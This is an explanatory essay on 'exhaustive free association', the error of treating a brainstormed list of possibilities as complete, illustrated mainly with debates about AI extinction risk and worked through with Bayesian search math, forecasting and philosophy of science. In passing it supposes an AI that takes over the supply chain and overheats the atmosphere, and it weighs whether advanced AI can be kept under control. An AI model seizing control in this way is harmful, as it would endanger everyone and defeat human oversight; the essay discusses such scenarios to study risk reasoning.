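# Exhaustive free association: the "I can't think of any more possibilities" argument in debates about catastrophic AI risk

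## What is "exhaustive free association"?

Exhaustive free association is a pattern of argument in which someone rules out every possibility they can think of and concludes that none remains, without a reason to believe the list was complete. J Bostock, a writer on the internet forum LessWrong, coined the name in October 2025. The pattern is common in everyday matters, such as when someone who has lost their keys checks the hook by the door, the coat, the bag and the kitchen table, can't think of anywhere else to look, and decides that the keys are not in the house, even though they may be under the sofa. It is also common in debates about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Someone considers a pandemic, a nuclear war and chemical weapons, judges that each would leave survivors, can't think of another method, and concludes that AI will not cause human extinction.

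Both people have learned something, because keys are mostly in the usual places, and finding four of those places empty makes it more likely that these keys are somewhere else. But neither person has grounds to treat the possibilities they checked as the only ones.

*The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* (Bostock, 2025) defines exhaustive free association as a step in a chain of reasoning where the reasoner rules out A, B, C and D and then adds, "I can't think of any more things it could be!" Bostock calls this an "antipattern", a programmers' term for a habitual solution that tends to backfire. Bostock published the post on LessWrong on 11 October and also posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong's moderators later curated it, selecting it for a wider readership. The moderator who announced the choice agreed that the argument was common and bad, but also thanked a commenter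 for pointing out that it is not obvious what makes it bad.

"These parts" are two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to reason better by studying how reasoning goes wrong. According to *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist writing in the magazine Asterisk, it began in the comments section of the group blog Overcoming Bias, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor there, started LessWrong as a separate forum in 2009. Effective altruists try to work out how to help others as much as possible with their time and money, and then do it. Members of both worry a good deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

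They often ask one another for a "p(doom)", the probability a person assigns to AI causing such a catastrophe. The term probably first appeared in a LessWrong comment in 2009, and it reached the wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. People who state a p(doom) differ on which outcomes count and over what period. These differences matter a lot to anyone listing possibilities. For example, a tyranny that AI made impossible to overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, but a list of ways to kill everyone would leave it out.

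### The hidden premise

Set out in steps, the argument about extinction runs as follows. A "route" is one specific way in which the outcome could come about.

1. AI could cause human extinction only by some route.
2. A pandemic would not kill everyone.
3. A nuclear war would not kill everyone.
4. Chemical weapons would not kill everyone.
5. I cannot think of another route.
6. *Hidden premise:* there is no other route.
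7. Therefore AI will not cause human extinction.

People who argue this way seldom state the hidden premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Suppose the three listed routes are R₁, R₂ and R₃, and C is a catch-all for "something not on the list". Extinction then requires R₁, R₂, R₃ or C, because C covers whatever the other three leave out. Even flawless refutations of R₁, R₂ and R₃ show only that extinction, if it happens, happens by C. An epidemiologist could check the claim about pandemics, find nothing wrong with it, and still have no view on whether C is empty.

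The same problem arises when people try to explain something that has already happened. Bostock illustrates this with a comic poem in a footnote. An old "fox-frog" in a swamp hears trees falling. There has been no storm, no herd of elephants has passed, the ground has not shaken and the river is low, so it concludes that the noises are in its head. Steamrollers, which it had not considered, then flatten it. This reasoning depends on a complete list of possibilities, as the argument about extinction does, but it leads to belief in whichever explanation remains, however odd, rather than to a denial.

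Few people who discuss AI claim certainty, and Bostock's standard doesn't require it. A list is good enough if it covers all the ways something could happen or at least "most of the probability mass". Suppose the routes are mutually exclusive and a forecaster gives the listed ones a combined probability of 0.9 percent. If those account for nine tenths of the real total probability, the total is 1 percent and the omissions hardly matter. If they account for one tenth, the total is 9 percent. The list and the 0.9 percent are the same in both cases, so the forecaster can only tell which is true with knowledge from outside the list, about the subject or about how well such lists have done before.

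### Lists that do the job

Mathematicians often make valid arguments by elimination. In a proof by cases, they divide a problem into cases, show that the cases cover everything, and prove the result in each. For example, they can prove this way that n² + n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, n² is also even, and the sum of two even numbers is even. If n is odd, n² is also odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. Every whole number is even or odd by definition, so the proof doesn't rely on anyone having searched for a third case and failed to find one.

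Bostock gives the example of a conjecture that mathematicians have reduced to exactly 523 cases and then confirmed in each one. Checking the cases may be tedious, but Bostock says the hard part is proving that infinitely many possibilities reduce to those 523. The argument about extinction leaves the corresponding premise unstated, namely that its list covers every possibility. Someone who skipped the proof and checked whichever 523 cases came to mind would do nearly all of the visible work but prove nothing about the remaining cases.

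In ordinary life, people can rarely prove that a list is complete, but they can still have good reason to trust it. Somebody planning a party can write down food, drink, chairs, music and invitations and be fairly sure of having the essentials, because they have been to many parties and seen what people need. In forecasting terms, the planner has a good reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their frequencies to guide a forecast. Bostock accepts lists of this kind if the new case has one obvious reference class, or at least one that is clearly the best and most specific. For example, "car" is a better class than "mode of transport" for predicting the properties of a Honda. A horse is harder because it is both a herbivore and a mode of transport, and the two classes may give conflicting predictions.

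A party planner therefore has some reason to trust the list, but less than the mathematician has. Advanced AI is closer to the horse example. One person may group it with earlier technologies, most of which people learned to control, while another may group it with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for less capable ones.

### Where Bostock finds it

The post gives four examples, mostly as illustrations rather than as the basis of its case. In computer security, ordinary caution means blocking the attacks one can think of and calling the system safe, but Bostock thinks real security begins when a defender stops relying on that inference. Superforecasters, forecasters with a record of high accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years, gave human extinction from AI a very low probability. Bostock says this was because they ruled out a few familiar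 weapons and never considered an AI that takes over the supply chain and heats the atmosphere to 150°C as a by-product of industry. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, compared how much welfare different animals are capable of, and Bostock objects that its researchers free-associated both the traits to look for and the theories of consciousness to apply. In the case of the "sun miracle" at Fatima in Portugal, the writer Ethan Muse rejected a very long list of explanations that did not involve God. Bostock sides with the blogger Scott Alexander, who traced the visions to an effect that people sometimes see when they look at the sun.

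Readers have challenged several of these descriptions. A participant in the superforecasters' tournament replied that most of the superforecasters never drew up such a list of weapons. If that is right, Bostock has misdescribed a prominent example, though the pattern could still be common.

### Why clever people fall for it

Bostock's explanation starts from the idea that bad reasoning among smart people is usually "almost good reasoning". Careful people do work through the possibilities, but an experienced planner and a careless one can produce lists that look alike. The two planners differ in how much they know about the subject, and a reader cannot see that in the list.

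Schooling may strengthen the habit. Bostock describes some people as not having quite left "student mode", and notes that arguments of this shape are common at school and university, where most of them are correct. A teacher who sets a problem has normally taught the methods needed to solve it, so a student who has tried all but one of the methods in the chapter can safely assume the last one will work. Outside the classroom, nobody has made sure that the answer is among the options. Bostock has no data on this, so it is best read as a plausible guess.

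The pattern also works on an audience. Someone who has spent months on a question can have an answer ready for each objection, and an opponent who runs out of objections can only say that there is probably an explanation nobody present can think of. That reply may be reasonable, but Bostock admits that it "sounds ridiculous" in a public debate. The pattern can also sway someone reading alone. If my first three objections have all met with good answers, I should expect less of my fourth, and Bostock agrees that an honest reader ought to adjust in this way. How much I should adjust depends partly on how far my search overlaps with the writer's. The writer published the argument because their own search had found no fatal objection, and my first three ideas are likely to be obvious ones that they also had. If we both stopped at those ideas, together we have done something closer to one search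 than two.

### The dispute over the name

Several readers accepted the pattern but objected to Bostock's name for it. Taken literally, "exhaustive free association" means free association that did exhaust the possibilities, so the name contains no criticism. One commenter suggested "arguing from (falsely complete) exhaustion", and another "non-exhaustive" or "attempted exhaustive" free association. Defenders of the name answered that the contradiction is useful. They argued that exhaustion in logic requires a rigorous procedure, while free association consists of thinking for a while and at some point declaring the search complete, so anyone who hears the two together should become suspicious. Another reader had taken the phrase to mean free association carried on until the person is exhausted. On that reading the name is accurate, since it describes the thinker's state without implying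 that every possibility has been found.

Another proposed name, "false exhaustiveness", describes the mistake directly, as a false claim that a list is complete. It also covers lists that come from a committee or a textbook rather than from free association. But unlike "exhaustive free association", it doesn't refer to brainstorming, which is when a person has the best chance of noticing the mistake and stopping.

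"Incomplete case analysis" is a term from logic for an error related to the false dilemma, in which an arguer offers two options when there are more. The commenter who brought it up, and who thought "incomplete categories" was even more accurate, argued that how an arguer came up with the options doesn't matter and that "free association" is a gibe at the arguer. "Incomplete case analysis" relates the error to a valid proof by cases, which makes it clear that repairing the argument requires either adding the missing cases or proving that there are none. But the term also covers a mathematician who forgets to check zero, even though that mathematician never argued that there were no other cases because none came to mind.

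The phrase "proof by lack of imagination" focuses on the thinker. The tournament participant favored a version of it because, by their account, most of the superforecasters had tried to picture an AI powerful enough to be worth analyzing as a threat and had mostly come up with nothing. A person can make that mistake without listing any possibilities, and someone with a rich imagination can still commit exhaustive free association by thinking of forty routes and overlooking the forty-first.

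Exhaustive free association differs from the similar-sounding "argument from personal incredulity", which *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker* counts among the weak arguments that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins attacks in his book. A person who argues from incredulity has thought of a particular possibility, such as the evolution of a complex organ by natural selection, and rejects it as too hard to believe. That person needs an explanation of how it could work. A free-associator hasn't thought of the possibility that matters, and so needs someone to mention it.

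"Argument from ignorance" is the oldest of the names. In 1690 the philosopher John Locke described a way of winning disputes in which one party demands that the other either accept a proof or produce a better one. *Argument From Ignorance*, an entry by the French research laboratory ICAR, quotes Locke's verdict that my opponent is not proved right "because I know not a better". This tactic closely resembles Bostock's trap for the unprepared debater, and it shows how the burden of proof shifts from one party to the other, which the other names leave out. Writers today use the term more broadly, for any inference that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true, or the reverse, even if no search or list is involved.

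One possible psychological cause is what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "What you see is all there is". In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he describes how people build the best story they can from the information they have and believe it if it is a good story. Fewer pieces are easier to fit into a coherent story, so knowing little can make a person more confident. This would explain why a short list can feel complete to the person who made it. Kahneman's idea is much wider than Bostock's, though, because it includes people who never searched for alternatives, whereas Bostock's concerns people who did search and treat the search as proof.

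People also disagree about whether the pattern is a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as "an argument that seems to be better than it really is", and separates formal fallacies, which have an invalid logical form, from informal ones, whose weakness is easier to show in ordinary language. Exhaustive free association fits either description, depending on how it is written down. Its form is invalid if the hidden premise is left out. Adding the premise makes the form valid, and the only remaining question is whether the list is in fact complete, or nearly so. A critic therefore cannot reject an argument of this kind on its form alone, and has to know something about the subject and how the arguer made the list.

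False accusations of fallacy are a real risk. LessWrong's wiki page *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who dismisses Einstein's statements about space and time as argument from authority, although Einstein's mathematical work is what makes them worth hearing. Bostock concedes that people could likewise object "Exhaustive Free Association!" to almost anything, and suggests some defenses: appeal to a reference class, show that the list is complete, or, best of all, rebuild the argument on stronger ground. Some readers thought this conceded too little. One pointed out that a person who finds the front door unlocked and concludes "I forgot to lock it" has also considered only the explanations that came to mind, and is usually right. Another asked Bostock what someone should do after searching for a possibility and failing to find one, if not lower its probability.

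## How far should a failed search for possibilities change a probability?

The reader who asked that last question was Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. He agreed that a watertight logical argument is better than a search, but pointed out that people usually can't construct one. Instead, they often have a limited search that found nothing. A Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them on new evidence, can't simply ignore that result.

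Shah treated Bostock's own post in the same way. Before reading it, Shah expected many people to follow such arguments much too far. Bostock had looked for examples and offered a few, which Shah thought were weak, so Shah became somewhat less worried about the problem.

How much a failed search should change a probability depends on the search's detection rate, which is the chance that it would have found a possibility of the relevant kind if one existed.

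### The formula

Let p be the probability, before the search, that at least one workable route exists, and let d be the detection rate. Suppose also that there are no false finds, meaning that the searcher never mistakes an unworkable route for a workable one. The search can then fail in two ways. Either a route exists and the searcher misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no route to find, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that a route exists, given that the search failed, is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

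p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster starts at p = 20 percent on each of 1,000 questions, and a route exists in 200 of them. A searcher with a detection rate of 50 percent finds a route in 100 of those 200 and misses it in the other 100. The search also fails on the 800 questions where no route exists, so the probability that a route exists after a failed search is 100 out of 900, or 11 percent. With a detection rate of 90 percent, the searcher misses only 20, and the probability is 20 out of 820, or 2.4 percent. With a detection rate of 10 percent, the searcher misses 180, and the probability is 180 out of 980, or 18 percent. The starting figure of 20 percent is an illustration, not an estimate for AI.

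A failed search multiplies the odds that a route exists by 1 − d, where d is the detection rate. To lower the probability from 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to 0.4 percent (odds of 1 to 249) by this step alone, 1 − d has to be about 4/249, which means a detection rate of about 98.4 percent. Such a search would miss an existing route only about once in 62 attempts, and few people would claim that reliability for an afternoon's brainstorming on an unfamiliar subject.

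But a forecaster who ends at 0.4 percent may have started lower than 20 percent. From 2 percent, a detection rate of about 80 percent is enough to reach 0.4 percent. A low final figure therefore doesn't prove that someone trusted a search too much. However, a forecaster who started low needs reasons other than the failed search, because using that failure both to set the starting figure and to lower it would count the same evidence twice.

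Assuming that the searcher never reports a false find makes little difference here. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use a more general formula that allows for false alarms. Suppose a searcher with a detection rate of 90 percent wrongly reports a route on a tenth of the questions where none exists. A search that reports nothing then lowers the probability that a route exists from 20 percent to 2.7 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if the searcher made no false reports.

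Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, also prove that looking for good arguments for a hypothesis and finding none lowers its probability under fairly weak conditions, whatever the exact probabilities involved. The person searching must be unsure how many good arguments exist, and a larger number must make both the hypothesis and a successful search more likely. The failure must also affect the hypothesis's probability only through what it suggests about that number. The same reasoning works for routes, so Shah is right that an empty search is normally some evidence.

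Eva and Hartmann also warn against counting the lack of good arguments for a claim while ignoring the lack of good arguments against it. For example, someone who has found no workable route to extinction from AI may also have looked for a convincing demonstration that people can keep advanced AI under control, and not found one. That second failure should raise their estimate of the risk, by an amount that again depends on how likely they were to find such a demonstration if it existed.

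### Lost keys, timetables and ghosts

Another commenter defended the method with the example of lost keys. The keys are somewhere in the house, unless the commenter's wife has accidentally left with both sets. Each place searched without success makes it less likely that the keys are in the house, and after enough failed searches it is sensible to stop looking.

Suppose there is initially an 80 percent chance that the keys are in the house. If they are, there is a 40 percent chance that they are on the hook by the door, 25 percent that they are in the coat, 15 percent in the bag, 10 percent on the kitchen table and 10 percent somewhere else in the house. Suppose also that nobody overlooks keys in a place they check.

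| Places checked | Detection rate so far | Chance that the keys are in the house |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% |
| Hook | 40% | 71% |
| Hook and coat | 65% | 58% |
| Hook, coat and bag | 80% | 44% |
| Hook, coat, bag and table | 90% | 29% |

Someone who has checked four places and says the keys are not in the house is probably right, but will be wrong more than a quarter of the time. The detection rate is high because people know where they tend to leave their keys. Someone who forgets to check the coat has a detection rate of only 65 percent after the other three places, and should still think the keys are probably at home.

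The commenter also noted that the search should count for less if the remaining explanation is absurd, such as God or aliens. Suppose the only alternative is that a burglar broke in, took the keys and touched nothing else, and that this had a probability of one in a thousand before the search. After a search of the same four places, the chance that the keys are in the house is still 99 percent, because they are far more likely to be under the sofa than to have been taken by such a burglar.

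Searches of written records work in the same way. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a railway timetable that doesn't list a stop at Hatfield. A passenger can safely conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list all the stops. They contrast this with the organizer of a staff picnic saying that a colleague called Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is hardly a reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but the evidence gets stronger with each reply and is conclusive once everyone has replied. In their experiment with 72 students, confidence in such conclusions varied considerably depending on whether the record was a library catalogue, a timetable, a set of medical notes or a newspaper archive.

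Many textbooks treat "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" as a standard example of the fallacy called the argument from ignorance. "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" has much the same form, but it can be a good argument if researchers have run proper trials. The ghost argument is bad because a search for a proof that there are no ghosts would probably fail whether or not there are any. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak". Exhaustive free association fits this description if the arguer lowers a probability by a suitable amount. It doesn't fit if the arguer treats the failed search as proof, which would be justified only if the search was certain to find any possibility that existed.

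### Ten searchers with the same blind spot

Asking more people is one remedy for a low detection rate. If ten searchers each have a detection rate of 50 percent and their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a route is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Their combined detection rate is therefore 99.9 percent. If they all found nothing, a probability that started at 20 percent would fall to about 0.02 percent.

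Now suppose all ten have exactly the same blind spots, so that if one misses a route, they all do. The joint detection rate is still 50 percent, and the probability falls only to 11 percent. The other nine have added nothing, but a report that ten experts looked and found nothing would read the same in both cases.

Real groups fall in between, but even a small overlap in what their members miss can undo most of the benefit. Suppose that, if a route exists, there is a 10 percent chance that none of the ten would think of it, perhaps because they all studied the same subject and read the same books. Otherwise they search independently, and each still has an overall detection rate of 50 percent. The group's detection rate then can't exceed 90 percent, and the probability that a route exists falls to 2.4 percent. That is about a hundred times the figure for fully independent searchers, and adding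 another ninety people with the same blind spot would barely change it.

Investigators met this problem when they looked for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Its two flight recorders each carried a beacon meant to emit a sound signal under water. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later accounted for that silence by applying the rule above to 75,000 possible positions of the wreck. The more likely the earlier searches were to have found a wreck at a position, the more that position's probability fell.

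The team estimated that a beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 90 percent chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If each beacon survived or broke independently of the other, the ships had a 92 percent chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons were so close that both would survive or both would break, the chance was 72 percent. The team thought the second case was more likely and settled on 77 percent. A second beacon adds little protection against a crash violent enough to break both. Similarly, a second expert adds little protection against a mistake that the whole profession makes.

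### When the argument itself may be wrong

A person can also list every route and make a mistake in ruling one of them out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a rule that covers both kinds of error. Let X be the catastrophe and A be "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. A safety report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X|A). To get P(X), the reader also needs to estimate how likely the report's argument is to be flawed and how high the risk would be if it is.

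Suppose somebody argues that the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1 percent. A reader thinks the argument has a 90 percent chance of being sound and that the risk is 10 percent if it isn't. The reader's estimate of the risk is then 0.9 × 0.1 percent plus 0.1 × 10 percent, or about 1.1 percent, which is eleven times the figure in the argument. More than nine tenths of that estimate comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so refining the 0.1 percent figure would make little difference to it.

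Allowing for a flawed argument raises smaller probabilities by a larger factor. Ord and colleagues take the report that gives a probability of one in a billion and suppose that it has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* discusses the same reasoning in a legal setting.

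This 2017 work reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford on the safety of particle physics experiments. No human argument is reliable enough to justify accepting a probability that low at face value.

Serious flaws are fairly common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Some of their historical cases are also failures to list a possibility. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million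 years old. He didn't allow for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet, and he could have searched for missing heat sources for a long time without thinking of it.

A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions as the first. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists first argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. They then argued that if such black holes could survive and swallow the Earth, similar ones created by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument can hold even if the theory of evaporation is wrong.

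Cosmic rays also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a list of possible mechanisms. They have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce. If such collisions could easily destroy a world, many of those bodies should be gone, so their survival is some evidence against even the mechanisms that nobody has thought of. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in an earlier safety case of this type after another accelerator had been running for five years. The Earth's own survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to ask the question if it had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation still gave a very low risk. No similar natural record exists for AI systems more capable than people.

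One objection to the rule is that a flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in the middle of the range, but an estimate close to zero can hardly go lower. By the same logic, doubt about an argument for near-certain doom should lower that estimate. Another objection is that the rule would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

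A harder problem is how to choose P(X|not A). In the example about AI, the reader chose 10 percent. A reader who chose 0.2 percent, because extinction seemed unlikely even without the argument, would end at 0.11 percent, barely changed from the original figure. Two such readers can use the rule to find where they disagree, but not to settle which of them is right.

### Estimating the detection rate

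The same difficulty affects the detection rate, d. People can estimate d for lost keys from years of losing and finding them, but for the ways a new technology could cause extinction, d is itself a guess, usually made by the person who did the search.

The Air France investigators had sensors, specifications and data from earlier crashes, but their estimate of the detection rate was still far off. A search team found the wreck in April 2011, in an area the listening ships had covered thoroughly. The one recovered beacon produced no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery. Both beacons had probably broken in the crash, in which case the real detection rate was close to zero, not 77 percent. Stone and colleagues had already capped their estimates for the sensors at 90 percent because, in their experience, such estimates "tend to be optimistic".

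They were more cautious about the search from the air. Aircraft and ships had taken almost six days to find any floating debris, which seemed too long if the search had worked as the standard tables predicted. So the team assumed a 70 percent probability that the search had been useless for most of that time for some unknown reason, in effect adding a catch-all to their account of the search itself. They also doubted the beacons and drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says it would have been better to estimate the wreck's position and the state of the beacons together, so that hearing no signal changed the probabilities for both.

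The same approach works for a list of routes. Suppose a way of brainstorming about AI is equally likely to be good, with a detection rate of 90 percent, or useless, with a detection rate of zero. The average detection rate is 45 percent, so one failed search lowers a probability of 20 percent to 12 percent. Someone who treated a second search of the same kind as independent would lower it to 7 percent. But a useless method would fail both times, so the correct figure is 11 percent. Repeating the search never lowers the probability below 11 percent, because repetition can't rule out that the method is useless. To lower it further, people would need to test the method on questions with known answers or use a different method.

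A commenter who replied to Shah proposed a test of this sort for very low probabilities. An expert is well calibrated at 0.5 percent if, out of 200 statements about a subject that they give that chance of being true, about one is true. If the same expert searches for a possibility in that subject, fails to find one, and arrives at a probability of 0.5 percent, others have a reason to believe that the search was adequate. The commenter thought that someone without such a record, working in a new and confusing field or against an opponent who looks for whatever they missed, should distrust a figure that low unless it rests on a theorem or a physical law.

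Even 200 statements make for a rough test. If the events an expert puts at 0.5 percent happen 2 percent of the time, and the statements are independent, there is still about a 9 percent chance that no more than one of the 200 comes true. The events would then appear no more common than the expert claimed. Distinguishing 0.5 percent from 0.1 percent would take many more statements. Nobody has a record of resolved forecasts about human extinction, so a forecaster has to use one from other subjects, where the detection rate may be quite different. Experiments on how much people leave out of lists have the same limitation.

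But the commenter's rule can't apply to every claim about the future. If 1,000 possibilities exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, so most of them must be below 0.5 percent. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, whose organizers can rely on probabilities below one in a million because they know how many tickets there are. A forecaster who gives AI extinction a very low probability has no such count, but may have other grounds, such as evidence that AI systems will stay under human control or that people could survive almost anything. Those grounds would justify the low figure better than failing to think of a route to extinction.

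## When is the best explanation anyone has thought of good enough?

The commenter who brought up the unlocked door was defending a way of reasoning. People who conclude that they forgot to lock a door can't list every way it could have ended up unlocked. They compare the explanations that come to mind and believe the one that best accounts for the evidence, judging by how simple it is and how well it fits with what else they know. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. The commenter argued that if exhaustive free association is a fallacy, then so is this, and people would have to give up much of what they believe. Philosophers even use it to defend belief in an external world, since the best explanation of my seeing a table is that there is a table.

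The method assumes that the true explanation is probably among those considered. The commenter thought this assumption was often reasonable, and doubtful mainly when every explanation on the list seems bad. People who reject such an inference usually argue that another explanation on the list is better, and seldom that the true one is missing. But the rarity of that second objection is only weak evidence that the list includes the true explanation, because people can't name an explanation they haven't thought of.

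Bostock wants some assurance that a list covers most of the probability before anyone relies on it. The commenter thinks this is backwards, because people work out how probable an explanation is by judging how good it is and comparing it with others. The door example easily meets both standards, because forgetting to lock it is a good explanation and people know from experience the usual reasons a door is left unlocked. On an unfamiliar subject, they can judge only how good the explanation is.

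Another commenter compared the method to a murder inquiry, in which detectives follow the likeliest leads until further work isn't worthwhile. Someone replied that detectives who run out of leads don't conclude that the victim beat himself to death with a lead pipe, and offered as a closer parallel a police officer who has caught all the known murderers, is watching all the suspected ones, and predicts no murders next year. The detectives know that somebody is dead, so some explanation must be true. The officer, like people discussing extinction from AI, is predicting whether something will happen, and can go wrong by ruling it out on the basis of an incomplete list. The first commenter answered that enough failed leads should still eventually make suicide more likely than murder. That is correct, and it happens sooner if the detectives usually find the murderer when there is one.

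### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science had this argument long before LessWrong existed. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem discussed a famous attempt to determine by elimination what light is. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, while others held that it consists of waves in a medium called the ether. Newton's theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, assumed that if light did not consist of projectiles, it had to consist of waves.

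Duhem saw two gaps in this reasoning. Newton's followers had derived their prediction from several assumptions, including some about how water and air attract the projectiles. The experiment showed that at least one assumption was wrong, but not which one, so a determined physicist could have kept the projectile theory and changed something else. And even decisively refuting the projectile theory would not have proved that light was a vibration of the ether. In geometry, refuting a statement proves its negation, but the physicist "is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could equally well be a periodic electrical disturbance, which was not on Arago's list.

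But Maxwell's disturbance is also a kind of wave. A physicist who concluded from Foucault's result only that light was some sort of wave would have had less to retract than one who concluded that the ether vibrates, because a broader conclusion leaves fewer possibilities off the list.

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned the worry into a general objection to inference to the best explanation, arguing that the explanation we select may be "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which he co-wrote, restates the argument. We can choose only among the explanations we have thought of, so we need another premise to conclude that the best of them is true. According to van Fraassen, anyone who thinks the best one is more likely true than not must already think that the truth is more likely than not to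 be among them.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the list includes the true explanation, and that if it does, there is an 80 percent chance that the leading candidate is the true one. The leading candidate then has a 48 percent chance of being true (0.6 × 0.8). It is more likely to be false than true, even though it is four times as probable as all its listed rivals together.

The best-known reply is Peter Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993). Lipton split the objection into two premises: scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of, and they have no reason to expect a true theory among them. If both were true, a scientist who believed the best available theory would be like a sports fan who expects Britain's top miler to win Olympic gold without knowing anything about the runners from other countries.

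Lipton pointed out that scientists don't need a full list of theories to be sure of including the truth, because either a theory or its negation must be true. If scientists can rank theories reliably, they can rank that pair and so tell whether the theory is probably true. A skeptic could answer that the negation, which is usually the less interesting claim, will nearly always rank higher. Lipton replied that scientists often rank the interesting claim first, so the skeptic must either accept those results or stop granting that scientists rank reliably.

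His other argument is that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless they also thought of true ones fairly often, so van Fraassen cannot grant them the first ability while denying them the second. Scientists judge a new theory using theories they already accept about how their instruments work, what the data mean and which ideas are plausible. If most of those background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable too. But scientists chose the background theories by ranking earlier candidates, so their rankings can be reliable now only if the truth was fairly often among those candidates.

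This is a good answer to the idea that scientists might *always* miss the truth while judging well among their candidates. It is a weaker defense of any single inference, as Lipton acknowledged when he said that scientists sometimes fail to think of even an approximately correct answer. It helps most in a mature science, where people have tested the background theories for generations. Someone at the start of an inquiry has few such theories. Lipton suggested that a more accurate name for the method might be inference to the best explanation "if the Best is Sufficiently Good".

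Other philosophers have tried to build that caution into the rule. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* distinguishes people who revise the rule from people who argue that the objection is confused. Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots* (2024) revises the rule to allow the inference only to someone who has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which normally means waiting until fairly late in an inquiry. A homeowner with an unlocked door meets that condition at once, but an amateur who has spent an evening on a new subject probably doesn't.

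### What Darwin didn't think of

Van Fraassen objects that the truth *could* be missing from the list. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that it often has been. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even though the evidence they had supported those alternatives about equally well. Later scientists found the alternatives, and Stanford considers this record the main threat to belief in scientific theories.

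One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which Novick and Scholl examine in detail in *Presume It Not*. Darwin wanted to explain why children resemble their parents, why animals sometimes show the features of distant ancestors, how some creatures regrow lost limbs, and how acquired characteristics could be inherited, as he believed they were. He proposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive organs. Parents pass them to their offspring, where they direct the growth of parts like those they came from. In his theory, ancestral features return when gemmules have stayed dormant for several generations, and lost limbs regrow because gemmules are drawn to the site of the amputation.

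This "pangenesis" covered all the facts Darwin thought most important. In public he called it a provisional hypothesis, but in 1868 he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that he felt sure that if the theory failed now, it would one day reappear under another name.

Darwin assumed that the parent's body produces the offspring's body, with gemmules as the link between them. He didn't consider that both might develop from hereditary material passed down the generations, so that a father's nose and his daughter's nose have a common cause. Modern genetics has this structure. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits, found no sign of gemmules in it, and in the 1870s developed a common-cause theory. Even then, according to Stanford, Darwin didn't recognize it as a serious rival. So someone can be told about a possibility they missed and still not take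 it seriously.

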